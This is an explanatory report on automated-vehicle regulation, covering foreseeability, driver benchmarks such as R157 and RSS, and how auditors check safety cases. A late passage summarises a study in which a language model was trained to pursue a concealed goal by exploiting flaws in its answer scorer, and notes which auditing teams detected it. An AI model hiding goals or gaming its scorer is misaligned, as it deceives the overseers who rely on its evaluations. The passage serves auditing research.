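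The example is weaker than it looks, because exhaust fumes in closed garages are a well-known danger. A reviewer who listed everything the software could switch on and asked what might happen if it did so at the wrong time would probably have thought of them. The maker would very likely be liable under the EU directive anyway. The argument is stronger for a system with many powers and no fixed task, because the kinds of harm it could cause are much harder to list than a shuttle's.

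Later writers have mostly tried to bypass foreseeability or apply it to other parties. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, proposed that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay for injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, without proof of a defect. Andrew Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, applied the question to users instead of manufacturers, such as doctors who rely on a diagnostic program. A user has no test data or access to the model, so it is more plausible that he could not have anticipated its errors. The shuttle's dispatcher may therefore have a good defence even if the manufacturer has none.

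### Four hard cases

A driverless lorry on a fixed motorway route meets a mattress standing on its edge. The EU regulation requires the system to detect suddenly appearing obstacles and gives debris and lost loads as examples, so the manufacturer cannot claim that the situation was unforeseeable. A purely statistical test might give a different answer. Suppose that lorries meet an object in their lane once in 1,000 hours, that one object in 50 is a mattress, and that one mattress in 100 is standing on its edge. If "foreseeable" means at least once in a million hours, an object in the lane qualifies and so does a mattress (once in 50,000 hours), but a mattress on its edge (once in 5 million hours) does not. Any event becomes rare if it is described in enough detail, so the description should include only details that change what the vehicle ought to do. The mattress's orientation should be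 left out, because the lorry has to avoid it either way.

A child dressed as a pumpkin runs in front of an autonomous shuttle, whose network classifies her as a balloon. No test covered pumpkin costumes, but children wear costumes every October, engineers know that unusual clothing confuses image classifiers, and injury to a pedestrian is the most obvious harm a vehicle can do. The manufacturer did not have to foresee the costume, because it could have required the shuttle to brake for any object of that size entering its path, however the classifier labelled it. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 had a more basic problem. US accident investigators found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

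Suppose the shuttle swerves into a wall on a clear road, and engineers replay the logs but cannot find the reason. The swerve may still have been foreseeable, because foreseeability depends on what people could have expected beforehand, not on whether they can explain it afterwards. In a negligence case, the lack of an explanation helps the maker, since the injured passenger has to show what a careful company would have done differently. Under the EU directive, it is more likely to help the passenger. Courts must presume a defect when an obvious malfunction causes damage during reasonably foreseeable use, and the maker then has to rebut the presumption. Many American courts also let a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that a defect normally causes.

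A competitor's shuttle once failed to detect a lowered level-crossing barrier. Must a manufacturer now test its own shuttle for this? One event is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If the competitor's fleet had driven 10 million hours, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 400 million hours to one in 1.8 million. But the event shows that the failure is possible, and a barrier test is cheap, so there is a good case for testing.

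What counts as foreseeable depends largely on what the manufacturer could have known. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that knowledge counts against a producer only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The court's adviser had illustrated this by contrasting research published in English with a Manchurian researcher's paper in a local Chinese journal. A report of a competitor's product failure is accessible if a regulator publishes it, but may not be if it stays in the competitor's database. The new directive extends the relevant period for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example through software updates, so a report published after the sale can matter too.

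### Whether foreseeability can be a number

de Gelder and Op den Camp tried to replace some of this judgement with an exposure rate. A situation is reasonably foreseeable, in their definition, if the likelihood of encountering it exceeds a threshold. They sort traffic into categories, count how often each occurs per hour, and estimate how its details vary. They then find a range of values such that a vehicle encounters something outside it only as often as the threshold allows:

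*encounters per hour × probability of a value outside the range = threshold*

The data came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times, 63 hours in all. The car ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. With a threshold of 0.1 per hour, the range must therefore include all but 0.1 / 20.6 = 0.49% of these cases.

They estimated the ranges in two ways. The first fits a smooth curve to all the data. The second uses only the most extreme tenth and fits a type of curve that statisticians use for rare values. They found the following limits.

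| Limit of what is foreseeable | Method | Threshold 0.1 per hour | Threshold 0.01 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average braking of the car ahead | All data | 3.01 m/s² | 5.41 m/s² |
| | Extremes | 2.34 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |
| Speed of a car cutting in, as a share of one's own | All data | 70% | 10% |
| | Extremes | 81% | 42% |
| Speed of a slower car ahead, as a share of one's own | All data | 50% | 13% |
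| | Extremes | 62% | 27% |

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of threshold. At a threshold of 0.01 per hour, the first method classes braking at 4 m/s² by the car ahead as reasonably foreseeable, but the second does not. The researchers write that they cannot say objectively which of the possible outcomes is better, because there is "no objective truth".

An emergency stop on a dry road, at the grip assumed for the shuttle, reaches about 6.9 m/s². This exceeds every braking limit in the table, yet every learner driver knows that the car in front may brake hard. This is partly because the researchers had little data. They estimate that the hours of driving needed are roughly the inverse of the threshold, so a threshold of 0.01 per hour needs about 100 hours, and they had 63. They used both thresholds only as illustrations and suggest a much lower one for large-scale deployment.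 The data also came from daytime drives in good weather, so they are of little use for assessing a system that will operate on winter nights.

The threshold applies separately to each category of situation. With 50 categories, a threshold of 0.01 per hour leaves out one encounter every two hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have 5,000 "unforeseeable" encounters daily. Even with a threshold of one per million hours, the fleet would have one such encounter every two days. A manufacturer could also raise the total by splitting its categories, for example by counting cut-ins from the left and from the right separately, because the threshold would then apply to each one.

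A rate also leaves out the severity of the harm and the cost of preventing it. Under the heading "Accept the unmitigated risk", *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) works through the example of a tree falling on a German motorway. It starts from one reported incident in ten years, cautiously assumes one every five, and supposes that the system does not react. The tree is foreseeable in the ordinary sense (ISO 21448 uses a falling tree as its example of an event), but like the cricket ball it is too rare to require a precaution. The answer might change if the precaution were almost free. In a second *Wagon Mound* case (1967), the Privy Council held that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk that was easy to eliminate.

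A numerical threshold is therefore more useful as a minimum. Authorities could treat any scenario that occurs above a certain rate as foreseeable, whatever the manufacturer says, without accepting that all rarer scenarios are unforeseeable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that a system avoids reasonably foreseeable collisions if it handles all the foreseeable scenarios safely. This is true only if the list of scenarios is complete, which recorded traffic cannot guarantee.

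### The carmakers' objection

In February 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, answered NHTSA's request for comments on the draft GTR. The Alliance supported ratification but objected to what it called subjective thresholds. The draft requires safety cases to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without guidance on how to quantify foreseeability or how many scenarios are enough. The Alliance argued that this leaves manufacturers with open-ended duties and "an infinite test space", and it asked for practical guidance on the number of scenarios.

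No authority expects a test at every possible speed, though the test space is infinite in that sense. R185 calls only for reasonable coverage, and its drafters chose not to rely mainly on pass/fail criteria. A fixed number would also have the same problems as the exposure rate.

These replies explain why the text has no threshold, but a manufacturer still has to decide when to stop testing. In a type-approval country, it can agree on a target with the authority before the first sale. The objection is strongest in the United States, where a manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and might not learn that its target was too low until an investigation or a lawsuit.

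The Alliance's alternative does not solve the problem. It would rely for now on the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO defines by reference to society's moral concepts. The EU regulation's comparison with manually driven vehicles is easier to measure, but before release few manufacturers could make that comparison for deaths. More detailed guidance on R185 and GTR 26 is probably the best available remedy. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft meant to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules.

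### Judging foresight after a crash

Courts and investigators usually judge what was foreseeable when they already know what happened, and that knowledge makes the outcome seem more predictable. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 1995) tested this with a case about a city that could pay for a bridge operator to guard against winter floods. Of the participants who decided in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. Of those told that a flood had occurred, 57% judged the city negligent for not paying. Instructing participants to resist hindsight made no significant difference.

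Automated vehicles are particularly exposed to this effect because their makers exclude so many rare situations from testing. Suppose a manufacturer excludes 1,000 situations, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in the fleet in a given year. The chance that at least one occurs is about 63%. If one does, the court will see a video of it and a simple test that would have caught the problem, but not the other 999 situations, for which the same effort would have achieved nothing. However, the manufacturer could have done this calculation too. It could have foreseen about one such event a year, even though no particular one was likely, and a careful company would have checked whether the system at least slows down when it meets something strange.

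The best protection against being judged in hindsight is a dated record of which situations the engineers considered, which they excluded and why. But such a record also proves that the company foresaw what it excluded. The Alliance warned NHTSA that evidence-gathering in US lawsuits is broad, and asked that internal safety analyses be protected from use as admissions. Without protection, a company may find it safer not to write down rare hazards, or not to look for them. Complete secrecy would be worse for victims, who often have no other way to find out what the maker knew. A court could instead treat a reasoned exclusion as evidence of care if the reasons were sound at the time, and treat a failure to look for hazards at all as evidence against the company.

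## The standard of a competent and careful driver

Even when a danger was foreseeable, someone must still judge how well the vehicle should have dealt with it. An automated car may detect a cyclist, brake and still hit her, when a better system would have stopped in time. The UN rules and British law both compare the car with a competent and careful human driver.

The draft of R185 quoted in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The draft of GTR 26 had almost the same wording. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to frame safety principles so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and so that British roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. Robotaxis could meet the first aim but not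 the second if low fares drew passengers off trains and added traffic to the roads.

### Average, careful and perfect drivers

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through his own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

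The average driver is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose these people drive 10% of all miles and have eleven injury crashes per million miles, while sober, attentive people drive the other 90% and have one. The average is then two. A system with 1.5 crashes per million miles would have 25% fewer crashes than the average driver but 50% more than the careful one. In workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned, members of the public accepted the "careful and competent" standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average.

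The benchmark does not require a car to match a perfect driver, who would look in every direction at once and brake without delay. A car that could react in 0.2 seconds may therefore comply even if it reacts no faster than a person. Some respondents to the British government called the standard unambitious for this reason. The department replied that nobody has defined a higher one, and that requiring more than the UN standard could delay vehicles that would save lives.

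*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the lane-keeping rule (R157), is more demanding in places. It expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that a careful driver could not. It also requires the system to avoid any collision that "can be safely avoided without causing another one". Read literally, this applies even when no human could have avoided the collision.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft GTR's central principle is that a system must meet both the competent and careful driver standard and a separate requirement, "absence of unreasonable risk". The risk requirement covers computer faults and misuse as well as the quality of the driving, but its meaning varies between texts. R157 defines unreasonable risk as an overall level higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".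 The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles compare the risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, and do not mention care. The system with 1.5 crashes per million miles would fail under R157's definition, but could pass under the Commission's if "manually driven" means driven by the average person.

### From a driver to a formula

R157 shows how regulators can turn the benchmark into numbers. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A common danger there is a slower car that cuts in. The system must avoid hitting it if

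*time to collision > relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, *v*. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs *v*²/12 metres to lose that speed, and dividing this distance by *v* gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before braking.

| Closing speed | Time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
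| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this rule therefore requires the system to cope with a car that cuts in 12 m ahead, but not with one 11 m ahead. The measurement starts when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The rule applies only if that car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

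#### The two drivers in R157

An annex to the regulation describes two imaginary drivers, whom authorities can use as guidance when they sort collisions into preventable and unpreventable ones.

One driver only reacts. Once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, which is as far as cars normally wander, he takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. His braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

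This driver and the cut-in rule give similar results for a gentle lane change. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide leaves the middle of a 3.5 m lane at 1 m/s sideways, and the closing speed is again 10 m/s. When the car's tyre is 0.3 m over the line, this driver has already used about 0.8 of his 1.15 seconds, if he recognised the danger at once. He needs a gap of about 13 m, slightly more than the 11.8 m in the rule. If the car swerves across at 2 m/s, he needs about 17 m. The cut-in rule does not apply then, because the sideways movement was visible for less than 0.72 seconds.

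The other driver anticipates hazards, takes 0.75 seconds to react, prefers to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and can reach 6 m/s². Suppose she is travelling at 90 km/h and a car doing 54 km/h starts to move into her lane 70 m ahead. By the annex's formulas, a gap above about 85 m would be comfortable, and one below about 57 m would require braking at her preferred limit of 4 m/s². At 70 m she brakes gently, at about 2.1 m/s². If the gap shrinks below about 20 m, she brakes harder than her preferred limit.

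These differences can change the result of a safety assessment. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) showed that the effect of how engineers describe a scenario depends on the system they test. Its four example systems were the cut-in rule, the two drivers and a formal model called RSS.

The driver models in R157 cover three events: a car cutting in, a car ahead moving out to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking. The regulation has a simpler rule for pedestrians. When the vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system only needs strategies to reduce the potential for a collision.

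### Safe distance in the RSS model

Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) in 2017. It does not imitate a human driver. It defines a distance from which a following car can always stop behind the car ahead, provided that both behave within stated limits:

*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c*

Here *v* is the speed of the following car and *w* is the speed of the car ahead. The following car accelerates at no more than *a* for the *ρ* seconds before it responds, then brakes at *b* or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than *c*. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

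If both cars are travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 2, 6 and 8 m/s², the safe distance is 30 m. If the following car can only be relied on to brake at 4 m/s², the distance rises to 58 m.

*Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) used a formula of this type to give the EU's draft wording a precise meaning. It describes *c* as the hardest "reasonably foreseeable" braking by the car ahead, so the value of *c* depends on the same disputed question of what is foreseeable. One of de Gelder and Op den Camp's limits for foreseeable braking was 5.41 m/s². Using that value for *c* reduces the required distance in the first example from 30 m to 11 m, less than half a second's travel. Their lowest limits would reduce it to zero. The proof is correct for each of these values, but it does not cover cases where the car ahead brakes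 harder than the engineers assumed.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its system with a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict") on two measures, collisions and collisions that cause injury. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the tests, in which another road user starts the conflict and the system has to respond.

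The model's response time is shorter when a hazard develops quickly, as when a car suddenly swerves, than when one builds up gradually. Waymo's researchers fitted the model to data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. Engineers can also shift all the response times up or down, which is roughly like choosing a faster or slower section of the population. Waymo chose faster responses for conflicts with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, than for conflicts with vehicles. This makes its benchmark stricter where the people at risk have no protection, but the company sets the standard its own product has to meet.

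In 2022 Waymo published results from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona. Either Waymo's system or a model of an attentive driver replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The system avoided 75% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model avoided 62.5% and reduced the risk by 84%. The set of crashes was small, so the gap between the two depends on a few cases. The results suggest that an attentive driver is a demanding benchmark, since the model avoided most of these crashes. They are less useful for comparing the system with ordinary drivers, because the set contained only crashes that real people had failed to avoid.

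### What the driver models leave out

Most of these calculations begin when a danger appears and take the vehicle's speed at that moment as given. On the shuttle's wet hill, a driver with a delay of 1.15 seconds needs about 32 m to stop from 40 km/h, but he can see only 24 m. By this measure, a collision with a person beyond the bend is unpreventable. The shuttle is therefore excused for hitting her, even though it needs only 25 m to stop. But a careful driver with the same delay would have taken the bend at 33 km/h or less, so that he could stop within the distance he could see.

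Careful drivers slow down outside a school at home time before they see any children. R157 requires the system to adapt its speed to bends and bad weather, and to anticipate what pedestrians may do. It gives no numbers for either requirement, so an assessor has to judge whether the system meets them.

Distance formulas also leave out courtesy. A car can satisfy them all and still never let anyone merge, or wait so long at a junction that the drivers behind it take risks to get past.

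Sometimes a careful driver breaks a rule to avoid harm, for example by crossing a solid line to give a fallen cyclist more room. R157 allows something similar in one situation, where a car may leave its lane to let an ambulance through if national rules or common practice require it. Writing a general permission is harder, because a system with too much freedom could break the law to avoid ordinary inconvenience.

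Automated vehicles also make mistakes that hardly any attentive human would. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then drove towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 m. Comparing reaction times would assess only the first impact, not what the car did next. R157 requires a response to any collision that a careful driver would be expected to notice, and the draft of GTR 26 had a rule about remaining stationary after a crash.

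#### Judging behaviour instead

The Department for Transport prefers to describe careful driving as a set of behaviours: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with others and adapting to conditions. British driving examiners have helped adapt their assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering comparing automated vehicles with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for examiners.

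The behavioural test covers much of what the formulas leave out, since an examiner can mark a car down for approaching a school too fast. But the department also reasons that vehicles that show these behaviours will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This inference is much more reliable for people than for machines. An examiner who watches a learner for forty minutes does not need to check whether the learner can tell a child in a costume from a balloon, because nearly everyone can. A system that drives the same route equally well may still lack that ability. The behavioural test therefore has to be combined with evidence that the tests cover the operating domain.

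The department rejected a numerical target, such as requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. For some years, British deployments will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results. Collision records are also unreliable in some areas, and the results would arrive only after ministers had authorised the vehicle.

### Safer on average but worse for cyclists

Suppose a country replaces all its human drivers with one automated system, and annual deaths change as follows.

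| | Human drivers | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 5 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The system halves the number of deaths but kills two-thirds more cyclists. It could be acceptable under R157, which defines unreasonable risk by the overall level of risk. It would probably fail the EU's test for fully automated vehicles, which also compares risk in each safety-relevant scenario. Under the British draft principles, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the principles don't specify how large an increase is disproportionate.

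The argument for approving the system is that it would save fifty lives a year, but cyclists could object that they would bear a new risk so that other people could travel more safely. The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) warned that automated vehicles would change both the amount of risk and who bears it, and that there is no empirically verifiable answer to "how safe is safe enough?"

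In practice an authority rarely has to accept or refuse the whole system. Every vehicle in the fleet runs similar software, so the manufacturer can look for a common cause of the cyclist deaths. The authority could require it to keep the vehicles off busy cycling routes until it has fixed the problem, which would preserve most of the benefit. Noticing the pattern early is harder. In a fleet a tenth of the size, the expected number of cyclist deaths would be 2.5 a year instead of 1.5, a difference that chance could easily hide.

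### Objections from US carmakers

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that the benchmark in the draft GTR has no measurable baseline. The text does not specify which human drivers to compare a system with, or how a manufacturer should show that its system is equivalent. The Alliance argued that researchers are still working on this, and that writing the standard into law too early could make it less clear. It asked for measurable criteria based on scenarios.

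Proposed UNECE guidance treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and has the manufacturer explain how it determined and applied this benchmark. The manufacturer may use a reference driver, a set of behaviours or both, and the guidance does not presume that any of these approaches is better. It also says that manufacturers should take account of national differences and select driver data carefully. The assessor can examine the manufacturer's explanation, but two manufacturers can still choose different reference drivers. If one chooses a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and the other 1.15 seconds, the second driver travels 5.6 m further at 50 km/h before braking.

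The objection is therefore right about driving as a whole, though R157 shows that regulators can measure the standard for particular manoeuvres. The Alliance's preferred standard, the absence of unreasonable risk, relies on the same benchmark if a regulator adopts R157's definition. In Britain, industry respondents raised the measurability objection to a standard *higher* than careful and competent.

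The Alliance also objected that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" is an absolute rule. It argued that no system can guarantee this, because sensors get obscured, other people behave unpredictably and vehicles need distance to stop.

How the rule applies depends heavily on the word "cause". A car that another driver hits from behind at a red light is in a collision but has not caused it. WMG proposed removing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the UN requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable and others have nothing to do with the automated vehicle. Obscured sensors are a weaker excuse. If mud covers a camera and the car drives on into a pedestrian, the rule should apply, because a careful driver who could not see would stop.

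A May 2026 proposal from SAE, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would make the rule more workable. If the system was involved in a collision during the manufacturer's real-world tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause. If the system had contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the problem. In-service monitoring would cover later collisions, taking account of the law of the country where they happened. Under this reading, a single collision in testing would not rule out approval, though it might if the manufacturer could not explain it.

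NHTSA takes a position close to the Alliance's on measurement, saying that the data and metrics needed for performance standards do not yet exist. That is a good reason not to set one number for all driving, but a weaker reason to have no standard at all, because engineers can check a rule as specific as R157's for cut-ins on a track. Federal law requires that kind of objectivity. NHTSA could start with similar rules for a few manoeuvres.

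## What an audit examines and who carries it out

Whatever standard of driving the law adopts, someone outside the design team has to check whether the product meets it. Under type approval, the authority does this itself or designates a testing organisation, called a *technical service*, to act for it. Two UN texts, R185 and the draft of GTR 26 that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation commented on, also call for an independent review of the safety case.

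| Object | Manufacturer's duties (GTR 26 / R185) | Assessor's checks (GTR 26 / R185) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | 5.1 / 7.1 | 6.1 / 8.1 |
| Test environments, including simulators | 5.2 / 7.2 | 6.2 / 8.2 |
| Safety case | 5.3 / 7.3 | 6.3 / 8.3 |
| The vehicle, in confirmatory tests | – | 6.3.3 / 8.3.3 |

An auditor reaches the company's records and its trained model mainly through these provisions.

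### A claim about dusk

Suppose the manufacturer claims in the shuttle's safety case that, in light of 500 lux or more, the shuttle detects unobstructed pedestrians 30 m away, missing fewer than one in 1,000. Light is roughly 500 lux at dusk, and 30 m is a little more than the shuttle needs to stop on the wet hill. As evidence, the manufacturer offers 3,000 evening encounters without a miss, which is just enough by the 3/*n* rule.

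The auditor asks for the encounters sorted by light level and finds that only 60 took place below 600 lux. With no misses in those 60, the auditor can rule out only miss rates above about 5%, so the evidence supports the claim on bright evenings but not at dusk. The manufacturer can collect more data or raise the minimum light level.

A safety case does not show what its writers left out, so the auditor also needs the records behind it. She might pick one November evening, count the pedestrians in the raw video and compare her count with the manufacturer's. Engineers may have removed some encounters as "sensor faults", including two in which the camera had failed to detect anyone. Or the software may log an encounter only when it detects a pedestrian, so the record would leave out every pedestrian it missed.

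Spot checks usually find repeated problems but often miss isolated ones. If the engineers removed 2% of encounters, a random sample of 100 encounters from the raw video has an 87% chance of including at least one of those removed. If they removed only three out of 3,000, the chance is about 10%.

Under the European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the authority verifies the safety argument through "targeted spot checks and tests" and checks that the manufacturer uses the design and processes it describes. A short information document becomes part of the approval, and the authority receives a fuller package. The manufacturer keeps the most sensitive material, such as hazard analyses and validation results, but must let the authority inspect it, for example at the manufacturer's engineering site. The package and the sensitive material must remain available for ten years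 after production ends.

### The simulator and the test track

The manufacturer also reports 20,000 simulated encounters at dusk. The auditor asks which version of the simulator produced them and has ten of them run again. She can do this because the Commission's rules require the manufacturer to store every version whose results it used for certification, link each result to its version, and be able to repeat a run exactly, even if the model includes randomness. She may discover that engineers compared version 6 with real camera images but ran the tests on version 7, or that they compared the simulator only with images taken at noon. Repeating runs will not reveal an effect that nobody modelled, such as headlight glare on a wet lens.

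The same rules require evidence that the simulation staff are competent, but one sentence is hard to apply. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" on the staff's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this stops the authority from deferring to the manufacturer, but the drafters may have meant that the authority must not overrule the manufacturer.

The EU's minimum track tests include a dummy pedestrian that stands in the lane, crosses it at 5 km/h, walks along it or swerves within it. None of these tests specifies a light level. However, the regulation lists brightness among the conditions that the pass/fail criteria must cover, so an authority can choose to ask for a dusk test.

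Such a test is slow. On a clear evening the light may fall from 1,000 to 500 lux in about ten minutes, enough time for perhaps five runs, so 20 runs take four evenings. A shuttle that missed 5% of pedestrians at dusk would still have a 36% chance of passing all 20. But a single miss would be strong evidence against the manufacturer's claim, because a shuttle that performed as claimed would have at most a 2% chance of missing anyone in 20 runs.

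Under the draft GTR, confirmatory tests take place "at the option of the Contracting Party". The Alliance worried that these tests could duplicate the manufacturer's own, and suggested that authorities could instead audit the manufacturer's testing processes and results. That would be cheaper, but it would remove the check that depends least on what the manufacturer discloses.

### Volkswagen and products that recognise a test

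In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, then switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

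Regulators had approved these cars because they passed the laboratory test and Volkswagen's documents did not disclose the function. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013 with portable measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens, and both had passed in the laboratory but far exceeded the emissions limits on the road. The researchers did not need access to the software to find the discrepancy.

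A driving system has more signals available than a diesel engine for distinguishing a test from normal use, including its location, the absence of traffic and the appearance of a standard dummy. Test results can therefore mislead even if nobody intends to deceive. For example, if engineers train the pedestrian detector on recordings from their usual track, it may become very good at detecting that track's dummy but remain mediocre at detecting people.

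The Commission's rules also let a manufacturer modify the system for testing, for example by changing its map data, as long as the change does not affect the results and the manufacturer documents it. This is sensible, since a shuttle that has only a map of its own loop could not otherwise drive on a test track, but it means that the tested software differs slightly from the software in service.

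An auditor has several ways to reduce the problem. She can take a copy of the software from a shuttle in service and check that it differs from the test version only in the documented changes. She can bring her own dummy, in clothes the company has not seen. The best check is probably to compare test results with the product's behaviour in ordinary use under similar conditions, which is how Volkswagen was exposed.

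### The trained model and levels of access

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with a switch written in ordinary code. Moritz Contag and colleagues later found such switches in hundreds of versions of engine software by tracing the conditions that changed the engine's behaviour (*How They Did It*, 2017). A neural network that behaved differently under test would have no comparable line of code for an auditor to find.

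She can still ask how many training images show pedestrians below 600 lux, who labelled them, and whether any of the 60 dusk encounters are among them. If 40 are, the network trained on cases the manufacturer now uses to test it. Only the other 20 encounters then count as evidence, and they are compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between access to a system's outputs, to its internal workings, and to information about how developers built and tested it. For the dusk claim, these kinds of access would work roughly as follows.

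| Access | What the auditor can do | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Present pedestrians in different light and clothing, and count the misses | Rare failures, and the reasons for the failures she finds |
| Internal workings | Calculate which small changes to an image would make the network lose the pedestrian | Faulty labels, and tests that the company ran and dropped |
| Documents and staff | Read the training records and interview the engineers | Failures that nobody at the company has noticed |

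An auditor can learn a good deal from a system's outputs alone. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru gave photographs of 1,270 people to three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs were wrong on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but on no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. An auditor could test the shuttle's detector in the same way, with pedestrians of different heights, skin tones and clothing. But she has to choose the groups in advance, so she will not find a weakness in a group she did not think of.

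*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared levels of access more directly. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal, exploiting known errors in the program that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it. Four teams are a small sample, and a chatbot with a planted goal is very different from a camera that loses people in poor light. But the training data helped the successful teams, which suggests that an auditor should ask for the shuttle's training data too.

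The vehicle rules are vague on this point. The Commission's 2022 list of documents covers sensors, decision-making, hazard analysis and validation, but does not mention training data. In October 2026 the Dutch delegation proposed an "AI management system", according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal would set rules for how the organisation handles data and develops, validates and monitors models, but no technical requirements for the model. This would give auditors a clear reason to ask about the training images. They would still mostly be checking how the company works, and a company with excellent data procedures can produce a network that fails to detect people at dusk.

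### The company's processes

If the auditor finds that only 60 encounters took place near the limit, she should also ask why nobody at the company noticed. Auditing the safety management system is meant to answer that question. She might ask for the rule on how much evidence a claim needs, the minutes of the meeting where the company accepted the dusk claim, and an interview with the engineer who signed it. A typical finding is that the rule required a check at every limit of the ODD, but the engineer had two days to approve 90 claims.

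In the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system before it can get approval for a vehicle. Under the Commission's rules, the certificate is valid for at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer does not address immediately, and the vehicle may then lose its approval. The manufacturer must also show that it has regular independent internal audits, for example every two years.

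A scandal over breast implants shows how little an audit of processes may reveal. The French company PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding a European certificate for its quality system. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that time it neither inspected PIP's business records nor ordered tests of the implants. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

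### Requirements that do not match the checks

An assessor working from R185 also has to deal with requirements that have no assessment provision and assessment provisions that have no requirement. The UK's autumn 2026 paper on GlobalAutoRegs describes these mismatches.

The two gaps have different effects. Suppose a regulation required the shuttle's manufacturer to plan for a dispatcher's absence, but no assessment provision mentioned it. The manufacturer would still have to comply, but one authority might check for a plan and another might not, and both approvals would be equally valid abroad. Now suppose an assessment provision told the assessor to check the dispatcher's training, but no requirement mentioned training. The assessor could record poor training but would have no clear legal ground for refusing approval, and the manufacturer could fairly complain that nobody had told it to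 prepare.

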